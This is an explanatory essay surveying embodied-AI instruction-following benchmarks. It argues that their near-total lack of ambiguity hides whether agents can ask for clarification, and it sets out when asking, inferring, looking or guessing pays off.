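# Why benchmarks with almost no ambiguity cannot show whether embodied AI agents ask for clarification

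## Instruction-following tests and what they leave out

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a household robot or a program that controls a virtual body in a simulated kitchen. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) defines the field as the study of agents that can see, listen, act, reason and hold a conversation about their surroundings. Most tests used to compare these agents are narrower. In an instruction-following benchmark, the agent receives an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and moves objects, and a program checks whether the right objects ended up in the right places. These benchmarks leave out conversation, so they don't test what the agent does when it can't tell what the instruction means.

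Many of the agents now being tested are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and an instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the name for models that generate the control commands themselves, and excludes systems that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. Its history of the field includes Google's RT-1, which learned from 130,000 recorded runs of 700 tasks, and RT-2, which started from a model already trained on images and text from the internet. That became the standard starting point for later models such as OpenVLA and π0. A typical VLA therefore contains a language model, but this doesn't mean it can say anything to the person giving the instructions.

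### One episode, from instruction to score

An episode is one run of a benchmark, and consists of a scene, an instruction, the agent's actions and a check of the result. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, in three steps. They first took sentence templates from descriptions of everyday human activity and filled them with objects available in the simulator, producing instructions like "Open the drawer of the cabinet". They then picked a scene to suit each instruction and specified where each object starts. Finally, they wrote the goal as a set of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of the simulated world. For example, Open(X) is true when X is open, and On(A,B) is true when A rests on B. The simulation stops once every predicate in the goal is true.

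*PointACT* (2026) describes LIBERO as scoring each episode 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with test episodes that differ from the training data only by small shifts in object positions. The success rate is the share of episodes that end in the state the benchmark counts as correct. Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation recommends ten episodes for each of 40 tasks and reports an average success rate of 97.5% for π0.5, a successor of π0. Other groups run more episodes. *PAIR* (2026), for example, uses 50 per task, from the official starting positions. LIBERO is three years old and strong VLAs now score close to its maximum, but it is still widely used. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026) reports LIBERO success rates for a new kind of robot-controlling model.

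Other benchmarks work the same way. In BEHAVIOR, a suite of simulated household activities, a code module called *predicate goal* ends the episode when all the goal predicates hold. Automatic checks like this are easy to run and repeat, and they don't depend on a human judge who might be lenient. But Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFollow* that a check on the final state can fail an agent that chose the right object but fumbled the grip, and can pass an agent that reached the right arrangement through the wrong actions. The final arrangement also doesn't show whether the agent was in doubt.

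On some LIBERO tasks, a model can score highly without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports an experiment with a VLA that was shown the scene but not given the instruction. It succeeded in 90.2% of episodes on the suite about spatial relations, against 97.8% for the full model, and in 99.6% on the suite about different objects, against 98.8%. The spatial result is more surprising because those scenes contain two identical bowls, and the instruction is meant to specify which one the robot should move. But each layout goes with a single task, so a model can learn the task from the layout and ignore the instruction. On another suite, LIBERO-Goal, the same arrangement of objects is used for many tasks, and the model without language succeeded in only 9.8% of episodes, against 97.4% for the full model.

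Ordinary VLAs can still rely on instructions to some extent. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that when a π0.5 model trained with instructions gets an empty one at test time, its success rate on the object suite drops from 91.0% to 31.6%. The LangForce result mainly shows that an agent can earn points on the benchmark while ignoring the instructions. *LangGap* (2026) traces this problem to the practice of assigning one task per tabletop layout, and introduces a test with many different instructions for the same view.

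That repair means the agent has to listen, but not that it has to ask. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "ambiguity" for both. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene alone is ambiguous because it leaves the task open, but the instruction specifies the task. An instruction is clear if only one goal remains open after the agent has read it, given the scene and everything else the agent knows. It is ambiguous, in the sense that matters for asking, if two or more different goals remain open.

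### "Bring me the cup"

Suppose a person sitting at a kitchen table tells a robot, "Bring me the cup." The only cup in the kitchen is on the counter. The instruction is clear, the goal is something like On(cup, table), and the only difficulties are finding the cup, gripping it and not dropping it.

With three cups on the counter, the instruction and the robot's skill at handling cups are the same, but the person means one particular cup and has not said which.

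To score this kitchen in the usual way, a benchmark designer would have to choose a goal state. If the goal names one particular cup, and nothing in the scene favours it, a robot that grabs at random succeeds one time in three. If the goal accepts any cup, the robot succeeds whenever it manages to carry one, and the score no longer reflects the ambiguity. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a simulated household benchmark, has a check of the second kind, which accepts any heated potato slice on any counter top. That is reasonable for potato slices, but people tend to care which cup they get.

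The robot could guess, as most current VLAs in effect do. *Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same example, a user who says "Give me the mug" when there are several mugs on the table. It describes the usual design as "Listen-and-Act", in which the agent treats the instruction as unambiguous and carries it out. Guessing is quick, and it is sensible when the cups are interchangeable.

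A robot could look around before asking for clarification. Its camera shows the kitchen from one spot, and moving a few steps to the left might reveal that two of the cups are full of pens. In that case, the instruction was clear, but the robot hadn't seen enough of the room to know it.

The robot could also infer from context which cup the person means. The person may have just boiled the kettle and set one cup beside it, or may have drunk from the blue one every morning this month. Speakers count on listeners to make such inferences. *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) notes that people may name an action, describe an outcome or make an indirect request, whereas the instructions in robot training data are concise and regular, with the action, object and destination spelled out. Inference spares the person a question, but if the robot infers wrongly, the result is no better than a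 wrong guess.

An agent unsure which cup an instruction refers to could ask, "The blue one?" This is a clarification request, a question or other signal that asks what the instruction meant. It need not have the grammar of a question. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, cite studies of recorded speech in which the most frequent form was declarative ("you mean the blue one"), and they propose a test that doesn't depend on grammatical form. A remark clarifies an instruction if the hearer could not sensibly have signalled understanding first. "I know which cup you mean. Which cup do you mean?" is nonsense, so "Which cup do you mean?" is a clarification request. "I know which cup you mean. Do you want milk in it?" makes sense, so the second sentence is an ordinary question. Clarification requests account for roughly 3% to 7% of turns in the four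 collections of human dialogue that Benotti and Blackburn compare. The share is highest in a game where one player guides another through a virtual building, the setting most like a robot taking orders.

Asking a question takes at least some of the person's patience. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) included a penalty for asking in a block-building game for language models. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the model could ask one question for a 5-point penalty. The game included the penalty because, in a pilot without one, the models asked on almost every underspecified trial, and nobody could tell real uncertainty from a habit of always asking. Under the same scoring, a blind guess in the three-cup kitchen is right a third of the time and loses about 3.3 points on average, while asking and then fetching the right cup earns 5. In the one-cup kitchen,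 fetching the cup without asking earns 10, and asking first earns 5.

The last possibility is to act and be corrected. The robot brings a white cup, the person says "no, the blue one", and the robot goes back. This is repair, the exchange by which two partners notice and correct a misunderstanding. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, give an example in which a user asks an office assistant about a planning meeting, hears the time of an appointment with Grace, and answers "Sorry, I meant all-hands", after which the assistant gives the right time. Linguists often draw the boundary between clarification and repair differently. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) treats clarification requests as a special case of repair, since both address a gap in understanding. For a robot, it helps to distinguish them by timing, because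 a clarification request can come before the robot moves anything, while a correction comes after it has acted on one interpretation. Whether that delay matters depends on what the robot did in the meantime. Carrying the wrong cup across a room wastes half a minute, but if the robot empties the wrong cup into the sink, somebody may lose their tea.

### Agents without a voice

Of these five courses, the standard benchmarks allow only those that require no speech. According to Hugging Face, a policy in LIBERO outputs seven numbers at each step, six to move and turn the robot's hand and one to work the gripper. It has no output for words. ALFRED's thirteen actions cover walking, looking, handling objects and stopping, but not speaking. The person who gave the instruction isn't in the simulation either, so nobody can answer a question or correct the agent. An agent that would otherwise have asked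 for clarification has to guess like the rest.

The design of the test carries over into the design of the agents, or at least the two match. Lin and colleagues built a robot that does ask for clarification. When its language component detects an ambiguous instruction, it emits a signal that suspends control of the arm, asks the user a question and adds the answer to its record of the conversation. It repeats this until only one reading remains, then checks that the object is there before letting the arm move. One of their real-world tasks closely resembles the three-cup kitchen: "Pour the water from the cup onto the plate", where the intended cup may be red, green or white. When they compared their robot with three ordinary VLAs, they included the colour in the VLAs' instructions because the VLAs had no way to find it out. They also found that if they kept adjusting the language component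 while teaching the robot to move, it lost the ability to hold the dialogue entirely, so they had to freeze that component. This is only one system on one arm, but it suggests that the language model inside a VLA cannot be relied on to keep its ability to hold a dialogue when the training is all about movement.

Some benchmarks do include ambiguous instructions or dialogue, but they are exceptions. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) introduces a small benchmark with scenes such as two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. When told to "pick up the blue block", the agent succeeds by picking it up. When told to "pick up the block", it succeeds only by outputting a signal that it needs clarification, and reaching for any block counts as failure. Other benchmarks are built from conversations, such as TEACh, which records pairs of people talking their way through household chores. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action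 Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) describes typical instruction-to-plan benchmarks as implicitly assuming that the instructions are clear and that the agent can carry them out.

### The argument in brief

Imagine two robots with equally good hands. One asks "which?" whenever it faces three cups and an unhelpful sentence. The other takes the nearest cup, always. Now test both in four hundred kitchens with one cup each. The argument about what such a test can show is short:

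1. The instructions in the benchmark are clear.
2. On a clear instruction, a question gains the agent nothing.
3. The success rate records only whether episodes end in the goal state.

Therefore the success rate cannot separate agents that can ask when they need to from agents that cannot.

A VLA's 97.5% score on LIBERO is no evidence of whether it would be good or bad at asking for clarification if it could speak. This conclusion holds only where its first premise does. That premise is a factual claim about particular datasets, and it could be true of one and only half true of another. The blocks-and-apple test falls outside the conclusion by design.

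## Which unclear instructions call for a question

The argument's first premise is that the benchmark's instructions are clear. Checking this for a real dataset means judging each instruction together with its scene, because the same wording can be clear in a kitchen with one cup and unclear in a kitchen with three.

*AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks for robots, defines an instruction as ambiguous if, in the given environment, at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats ambiguity as depending on both the instruction and the scene. Its benchmark has 22,081 instructions set in 703 scanned rooms. Of these, 6,335 come from a batch that experts wrote to look ambiguous while being clear, such as an instruction about "the chair by the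 window" in a room with several chairs. An instruction can also leave the action open. "Deal with the cup" might mean standing it upright, moving it or throwing it away. Three annotators judged each instruction separately, and Ding and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes the cases that people would argue about.

### Measuring the doubt

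Write G for the person's goal, I for the instruction, S for the scene and C for the context, meaning everything else the agent knows, such as earlier conversation or the person's habits. The doubt that remains about the goal is the entropy

H(G | I, S, C) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where the sum runs over the possible goals and p(g) is the probability of goal g for a listener who knows I, S and C. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss carries one bit of doubt. With one cup, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. With three equally likely cups, each contributes ⅓ × log₂ 3, and the total is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

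*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses this calculation, with equal probabilities, to choose what a robot should ask. The best question is the one whose answer removes the most entropy on average, which can't be more than there was to begin with. Suppose one of the three cups is blue and two are white. A question about colour identifies the right cup a third of the time and otherwise leaves two cups, or 1 bit, so on average it removes 0.92 of the 1.58 bits. If all three cups are ceramic, a question about material removes nothing.

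Context lowers the entropy by making some goals more likely than others. If the person has drunk from the blue cup every morning this month, a listener might give it a probability of 0.9 and the other two cups 0.05 each, which leaves 0.57 bits. *PARAssist* (2026) describes trials in which a user stands at a washing machine and says "help me with the laundry." The robot has to work out what help the user wants from a history of recorded activity, which differs between trials. AmbiK deliberately omits earlier exchanges, so some of its ambiguous tasks might be clear in the middle of a real conversation.

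The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Ding and colleagues criticize other methods for judging ambiguity by the model's own confidence, since a model can be confident about an ambiguous instruction or hesitate over a clear one. If a robot is certain that the person means the white cup, the entropy is zero even if the person means the blue one. Benchmark labels should instead use the probabilities that a competent listener with the same information would assign.

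Entropy doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be. Ding and colleagues imagine a surgeon telling a robot to pass the vial from a tray that holds a harmless herbal extract and a lethal anaesthetic. If the two vials are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, less than for the three cups. But if the person would be happy with any cup, the goal is a cup on the table, and the entropy is zero no matter how many cups there are.

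Finally, S is the scene, and a robot rarely sees all of it. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes doubt due to an incomplete view, which the robot can reduce by moving its camera, from doubt about what the user wants, which only the user can resolve. In one trial, the user wanted a box of digestive tablets that was outside the camera's view. Two methods that could ask questions but couldn't look around each asked about the boxes in view, got an answer and took the wrong box.

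### Unclear in other ways

Many instructions cause trouble without leaving several goals open. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of instruction that a robot should not simply carry out, with 6,069 examples written for photographs from robot datasets. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, withheld action on 39.0% of them. The eight kinds include ambiguous instructions, such as "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", and impossible ones, such as "Put the keyboard inside the cup", and a robot gets credit for withholding action on either. A test of whether robots ask for clarification needs to separate the two, because the person's answer could resolve only the ambiguous instruction.

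Brief instructions leave out what the listener can fill in. In most kitchens, "Heat the bread" doesn't need to mention the microwave. The hard case is an omission that changes the task without leaving a gap. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which deletes information from tasks for software agents, gives the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" shortened to "Find me all users". The short version is clear, so the agent has no reason to ask. *LHAW* classes 18 of its 233 shortened office tasks as new tasks of this kind. Agents failed every time on 146, had mixed results on 54 and succeeded on the remaining 15. The program that shortens the tasks picks deletions that are likely to matter, so these proportions don't show how often people leave out something essential.

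A vague expression has blurred boundaries. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, complain that roboticists use these terms interchangeably, and propose keeping "ambiguity" for expressions with two or more distinct interpretations. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because nobody can say exactly where thorough begins, but a robot that wipes the whole table twice has probably done what the person wanted. "The large chair" clearly means an armchair if it is next to a footstool, but if there are two armchairs of nearly the same size, the blurred boundary of "large" means the person could want either one, and the robot should ask.

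An instruction can be clearly worded but leave the goal unclear if it depends on an unstated preference. Yeke and colleagues give the example "Hand me my favorite drink", said to a robot that can see several drinks but doesn't know the person's tastes. This request is ambiguous by the entropy measure, and one question resolves it. For this reason, *CATWAY* (2026), which reuses AmbiK's tasks to study when robots should ask, keeps only the preference type. *OntoPlan* (2026) gives a harder example, in which a user asks for "the vase Anna gifted me". That description fits exactly one vase, so it isn't ambiguous in the linguist's sense, but the robot has no record of Anna's gifts. The robot asked whether a particular vase was the right one and which of four bedrooms was the user's. It completed the task when the user answered, and failed when it got a fixed automatic reply.

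An instruction with a false presupposition assumes something untrue, as "Turn off the monitor" does when the monitor is already off. The robot should say so, and it may have nothing to ask. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a navigation test built around objects that are missing from the room named in the instruction. The agent has to go to the room, search it and report that the object isn't there. People make such errors fairly often, and the paper cites a memory study in which participants misplaced an item about once in every seven trials. A false presupposition can also lead to an ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends the robot to the kitchen for a plate that is really in the lounge. The user still wants the plate, so if the robot knows of one plate in the lounge, it can fetch it. If it knows of two, it can't tell which one the user means.

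An impossible request usually has a single goal that the robot can't reach, so the entropy is zero and the useful response is an explanation. Contradictory requests are less simple, such as Yeke and colleagues' example "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". A sensible assistant might ask which part of the request the person would give up, or whether it could use tongs.

### Short instructions that stay clear

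*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when instructions lose detail but keep a single reading. Despite the name, most of these instructions are brief rather than vague. They come from the household benchmark ALFRED, whose human-written instructions tend to be detailed. A model estimated how much detail each instruction could lose, and human annotators rejected those in which the extra detail was needed to tell objects apart. The rest were then shortened by rule. Three annotators, working separately and without knowing which rule had been applied, all had to agree that both versions meant the same thing and that the short one was unambiguous. This produced 1,303 pairs, about half of them set in kitchens.

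The rules fall into four categories with nine subtypes. The first category makes the description of an object less specific by dropping an attribute, referring to the object indirectly or making a number vague. The second shortens the procedure, so that "heat up the bread with the microwave" becomes "heat the bread". The third loosens a constraint, so that "on the counter next to the microwave" becomes "next to the microwave". The fourth removes reminders of things the agent should know or remember, so that "put the cup back into the fridge" becomes "put the cup back".

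Qu and colleagues ran six agents on both versions in a simulator. Four were vision-language models used as planners. The other two, ProgPrompt and ReAct, were ways of organising a planner. ProgPrompt writes the plan as a program, and ReAct alternates reasoning and action.

| Agent | Success, full instruction | Success, short instruction | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.5% | 28.4% | 34.7% |
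| Qwen2-VL-72B | 35.4% | 29.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.5% | 19.5% |
| ProgPrompt | 40.8% | 35.2% | 13.7% |
| ReAct | 31.0% | 25.9% | 16.4% |

The average relative fall is 19.65%, or about 8 percentage points, but without Qwen2.5-VL-72B it would be 16.6%. Empty plans, in which the agent proposes nothing useful, rose from about 12% to 18%. The effect was larger on a physical robot arm, where success fell from 77.8% to 45.9% over 270 trials. The models are older ones (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the size of the fall may not carry over to newer models. Qu and colleagues also report larger falls for larger models, with a relative fall of 4.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 34.7% for the 72-billion one. But the small model succeeded in only 1.9% of episodes to begin with, so its success rate had little room to fall.

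The individual failures are rather mundane. When told to "Wash the cabbage in the sink, put the cabbage on the counter", the agent did so. When the instruction no longer mentioned the sink, the agent tried to use something like the faucet. No cook would need to ask where to wash a cabbage. If the annotators were right, the short instruction has zero entropy, so asking about it would tell a competent listener nothing new. The agent lacks the ability to connect "wash" with the sink.

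Asking would probably still help these agents. If a user answered "in the sink", the agent would have the missing words, and its success rate would move back towards the level for full instructions. Asking might even be a sensible policy for a weak agent that knows it is weak. But the user would be making up for a defect in the agent, and would have to do it again for every similar instruction. On a test that counted only success after a question, the agent would score as well as if it had shown good judgement. Definitions based on agents' behaviour have the same problem. Pu and colleagues treat missing information as critical when agents always fail without it, so a clear instruction counts as underspecified whenever the agents are bad enough.

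There is some direct evidence that the short instructions contained enough information. Qu and colleagues added a general rule to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's prompt, telling it to concentrate on the target object and its final state, make no unstated assumptions and ignore incidental detail. The rule contains no task-specific information, but it cut the relative fall from 34.7% to 11.3%. It also lowered success on the full instructions from 43.5% to 40.0%.

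Some pairs may not keep a single reading. In one trial with the robot arm, "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table", and success fell from 50% to 10%. The short version is clear only if there are no other earphones within reach. Another pair omits the microwave from an instruction to cook a tomato, which leaves the method open in a kitchen that also has a stove. The person may not care how the tomato gets cooked, but concluding that requires a judgement about the person. Unanimous agreement among three annotators makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out, and a question could be justified when they occur.

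### Questions a robot shouldn't answer

VagueBench's instructions look incomplete but contain enough information. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies requests that do lack information they need. It covers embodied question answering, in which a person asks a robot about a building and the robot answers from what it has seen or goes to look. Existing benchmarks for this task assume that every question has an answer.

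In an initial survey, fifty non-experts each watched five videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone moving through indoor scenes and wrote two questions about each, 500 in all. Two trained annotators then tried to answer every question from the video. If both concluded that no reliable answer was possible, the question counted as one on which a robot should abstain. If their answers conflicted, a senior annotator decided, and questions that remained unresolved also counted as abstention cases. These cases made up 32.4% of the 500 questions.

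Wu and colleagues sorted these requests into five categories:

- Actionability limitation: the answer requires physical action, as with "What is inside the box in the center of the living room?"
- Referential underspecification: several things fit the description, as when someone asks what is on the white cabinet and there are several white cabinets.
- Information unavailability: the evidence isn't in the recording, as with "Who put the vase on the table?"
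- False presupposition: the question mentions something that isn't there, such as a teddy bear on an empty bed.
- Preference dependence: the answer is a matter of taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful.

Only the white cabinet example clearly calls for a clarifying question. A robot that asked "Which vase?" would be no closer to knowing who put it there. The user can't clarify whether the painting is beautiful either, though they could name a favourite drink. The 32.4% is therefore the share of requests a robot should decline to answer, and it should ask what the person meant on a smaller share.

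To build the AbstainEQA benchmark, annotators watched randomly chosen videos and wrote two questions of each type per video. For the part in which the robot moves around, they kept the target objects of 184 existing questions so that the routes would be comparable. Two other annotators checked every item. Wu and colleagues combined the resulting 1,636 questions that call for abstention with 1,636 answerable ones from an earlier benchmark, OpenEQA. A language model then wrote five paraphrases of each question, for a total of 16,360 items.

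The main measure is recall, the share of abstention cases on which the model abstained. Humans reached 91.2%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.8%, GPT-4o 32.1%, GPT-5 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.0%. All of these models are at least a year old. The models did worst on questions with several possible referents, the kind of unclear request for which asking a question is most useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on only 4.4% of these, compared with 86.3% of questions whose evidence was missing. No model abstained on more than 10.6% of the questions with several possible referents, while humans abstained on 88.6%.

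Prompting made the models abstain more often, but it did not make them better at telling when they should. When Wu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B that some questions might require abstention, its recall rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, but its accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable questions stayed at about 60%. With a detailed prompt, a robot that explores the building abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but its overall accuracy was 49.7%, about what it would get by abstaining on every question.

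Fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially, to 86.5%, but a version that Wu and colleagues trained without any images scored the same. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85.9%. Words like "who" revealed whether a question was answerable, probably because different groups of people had written the answerable and unanswerable questions. This is a serious weakness in a test of ambiguity, because ambiguity depends on the scene. The fine-tuned model gave the same response to "What shape is the mirror?" in a room with one mirror and a room with several.

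### How often are real users unclear?

The 32.4% can't be read as the rate at which people confuse robots, because the survey's participants were looking at strangers' homes and had been asked to come up with questions. They had no errand to run and no robot to answer them. People in their own kitchens have less reason to ask what is in a box they packed themselves. They would also mostly give instructions, and an instruction to fetch something can fail in different ways from a question about who moved a vase. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) describes a similar method, in which people watched short clips of household robots or imagined owning one, then wrote down what they might ask it. Surveys like these are good for collecting kinds of question, including ones researchers hadn't thought of, but they provide little evidence of frequency.

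It is also unclear whether the figure is too high or too low. Counting unresolved disagreements as abstention cases raises it, and so does using questions that didn't come from any real need. But people at home rely on shared history, and say things like "the usual one" to listeners who know what is usual. A newly delivered robot doesn't know, so its owners could easily be unclear more often than the participants were.

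The survey does show that ordinary people readily write unclear requests when they can write freely. Wu and colleagues also found that participants with more education wrote more precise questions, closer to the expert-written ones in OpenEQA, while those with less formal education wrote more ambiguous ones. If that holds more widely, a benchmark written by experts will understate how ambiguous users' requests are. Estimating the real rate of unclear requests would require recordings of people instructing robots in their own homes, and someone who could say afterwards what each person had meant.

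## When to ask and when to infer, look or guess

If one reading of an ambiguous instruction is much more likely than the others and a mistake would do little harm, the agent may as well act on its best guess rather than ask. A short calculation shows when asking is better.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess about the goal is right. Count a success as worth 1, a wrong act as a loss of L and a question as a cost of c, and assume that the person's answer settles the matter. An agent that guesses can expect

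p − (1 − p)L

An agent that asks is sure to succeed but pays for the question, which leaves 1 − c. Asking is better when 1 − c is greater than p − (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs, which is the missed success plus the harm.

With three equally likely cups, p is 1/3. Even if bringing the wrong cup does no harm (L = 0), the robot should ask whenever asking reduces the payoff by less than two thirds of the right cup's value. Now suppose the robot is 95% sure and asking reduces the payoff by 0.1. If L is 0, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the robot should guess (0.95 against 0.90 for asking). If L is 2, perhaps because the robot is about to empty the cup into the sink, the right-hand side is 0.15, so the robot should ask (0.90 against 0.85 for guessing). The robot is equally sure in both cases,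 so a fixed confidence threshold would get one of them wrong.

The rule depends on p, the probability that the best guess is right, and entropy can be a poor substitute for it. Suppose p is 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit if one alternative has the remaining probability, and about 2.7 bits if ten alternatives share it equally. The chance of a wrong guess is the same in both cases, so a question that identifies the right option is worth the same.

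L can also be negative. If the person can say "no, the blue one" and the robot then fetches the blue one, a wrong guess still ends in success, only later. If the delay lowers the value of success by 0.2, L is −0.8, and in the three-cup kitchen a question is worth asking only if it lowers that value by less than about 0.13. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ambiguous written questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, its method asked fewer questions than the other methods tested and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections.

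People's answers to a robot's questions can be unhelpful or wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a simulated robot that has failed at a task and doesn't know why. The robot incurs a penalty of 1 for a correct repair, 10 more for a wrong one and 3 for a question. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. With perfect answers the threshold would be 70%, so the robot should ask less often when answers are unreliable. If answers are unreliable but the penalty for a question is only 1, the threshold rises to 82%. If that penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

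Their robot can also consult another of its sensors. When an object slipped from the gripper, no method using camera images identified the cause more than 55% of the time, while a simple classifier using the robot's force measurements was right 99% of the time. The rule also covers looking. If a look raises the chance of a right guess from p to q on average, it is worth (q − p)(1 + L), and the robot should look if that exceeds the penalty for looking. If two of the three cups in a kitchen are full of pens, the robot can learn as much by moving a few steps to the left as by asking, without bothering anyone. Asking can't always replace looking, as the out-of-view tablets in Liu and Yang's trial showed.

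People seem to follow the rule roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) described situations to 120 participants, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask or to act. Their ratings for asking were about 20 points out of 100 higher under uncertainty, but no higher with the most uncertainty than with a little. This fits the idea that people ask once their doubt passes some threshold. Participants also favoured asking somewhat more when a mistake would be serious, as when the task was to break down a door with a sledgehammer. The cabinet example is a slightly odd test of clarification, though, because opening a cabinet is also a way of looking for the pots.

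In another experiment, participants imagined being a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. Participants asked about the customer's preference most often when it was uncertain and the full list of drinks was long. A model based on expected regret, which is (1 − p)(1 + L) in the simple rule, predicted their choices better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or how bad a wrong choice would be.

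### The case for inferring

In *Situated Instruction Following*, Min, Puig and colleagues (2024) argue that a good assistant should usually work out what the person means, because people say just enough for a listener who shares their surroundings and history. Someone who asks for a cup while pulling on rubber gloves at the kitchen sink probably wants the dirty one from the living room, while someone at the bathroom sink probably wants a clean one. Human listeners generally understand this without asking. Min and colleagues accept that clarification is sometimes necessary, but they note that it "comes at a cost", and that if a robot demands detailed explanations, its owner may prefer to do the job alone.

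In the rule's terms, they are saying that p is higher than the words alone suggest and c is higher than researchers tend to assume. Both claims are plausible. A household robot is supposed to save people effort, and one that asks a person in rubber gloves "which cup?" has overlooked an obvious clue to which cup they mean.

Their benchmark tests this kind of inference in ten simulated houses. The agent first explores a house in which nothing moves. Some objects then change places without its knowledge, and it receives an instruction along with a remark about what has happened. There are three types of task:

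- In the static tasks, the object stays where the agent saw it, and the agent has to put it on a piece of furniture or in a room.
- In the moved-object tasks, the person has taken the object elsewhere and gives a hint, such as "I took a cup with me. I'll be getting ready for bed."
- In the moving-person tasks, the person asks for an object and walks away, saying something like "I will be in the bathroom washing my face." If there are two bathrooms, the agent can follow for a few steps to see which one the person enters.

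The main score gives full credit for success by the shortest sensible route and less for a longer one. To test reasoning separately from vision, Min and colleagues ran some tests with perfect object recognition. In houses new to the agents, a planner built on GPT-4o then scored 81 out of 100 on the static tasks, 52 with moved objects and 38 with a moving person. A simpler agent that planned once at the start scored 56, 32 and 25. With learned vision, the GPT-4o planner scored 20, 16 and 13. These are 2024 systems tested on 40 tasks of each type, so the drop from static to dynamic tasks is more informative than the exact scores.

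The GPT-4o planner succeeded on 75% of ambiguous moving-person tasks but only 15% of clear ones. Clear tasks had just one plausible destination, but the agent often decided it didn't have enough evidence and followed the person anyway. The scoring exaggerates the difference, because following for more than 50 steps counts as failure only on clear tasks. Still, an agent that follows a person to learn something it could have inferred has much the same fault as one that asks needless questions.

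The benchmark supports part of the argument by showing that actions and surroundings can resolve an ambiguous instruction, and that the agents of 2024 were poor at using them. But Min and colleagues filtered the tasks so that targeted reasoning would solve them, and the agents had no way to ask, so the results can't show how often inference is enough in a real home or how it compares with asking.

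*HandMeThat*, a text-based benchmark by Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023), gives a better idea of when inference is not enough, because it includes requests that no inference can settle. A robot watches a simulated person work towards a hidden goal in a house with more than 200 objects, and then the person asks for help. In one example, she takes fruit from the fridge, puts it on the countertop and says, "can you hand me that one on the table please?" She wants the knife, because her next step is to slice the fruit.

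A program writes the requests by trading brevity against the chance of being understood, and sorts them into four levels. At Level 1, everything that fits the words would satisfy the person. At Level 2, the robot has to consider only things that would help with the person's goal. At Level 3, it has to consider why the person chose those words. For example, if there are books all over the room but only one coat, "pass that from the sofa" probably refers to a book, because someone who wanted the coat could have said "the coat". At Level 4, several possibilities remain after all this reasoning, and only some would satisfy the person.

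*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version of the benchmark to test whether an agent does better if it infers what the person wants before planning its actions. It compares GPT-4 Turbo, given detailed prompts, with a much smaller model trained for the task. The table gives success rates.

| Level | What settles the request | Humans | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, inferring first | Trained model | Trained model, inferring first |
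|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words | 100% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 | The words and the person's goal | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | The choice of words as well | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | Nothing the robot can observe | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% |

Inferring the intention first helped both systems at every level where the words alone weren't enough. When the trained model also had to name the part of the person's plan that the request belonged to, it reached 51% at Level 4, well above the human score. It could do this because some wishes are more common than others, and it had learned which ones from the program that also produced the tests. A robot might learn its owner's habits in a similar way, but from far fewer examples.

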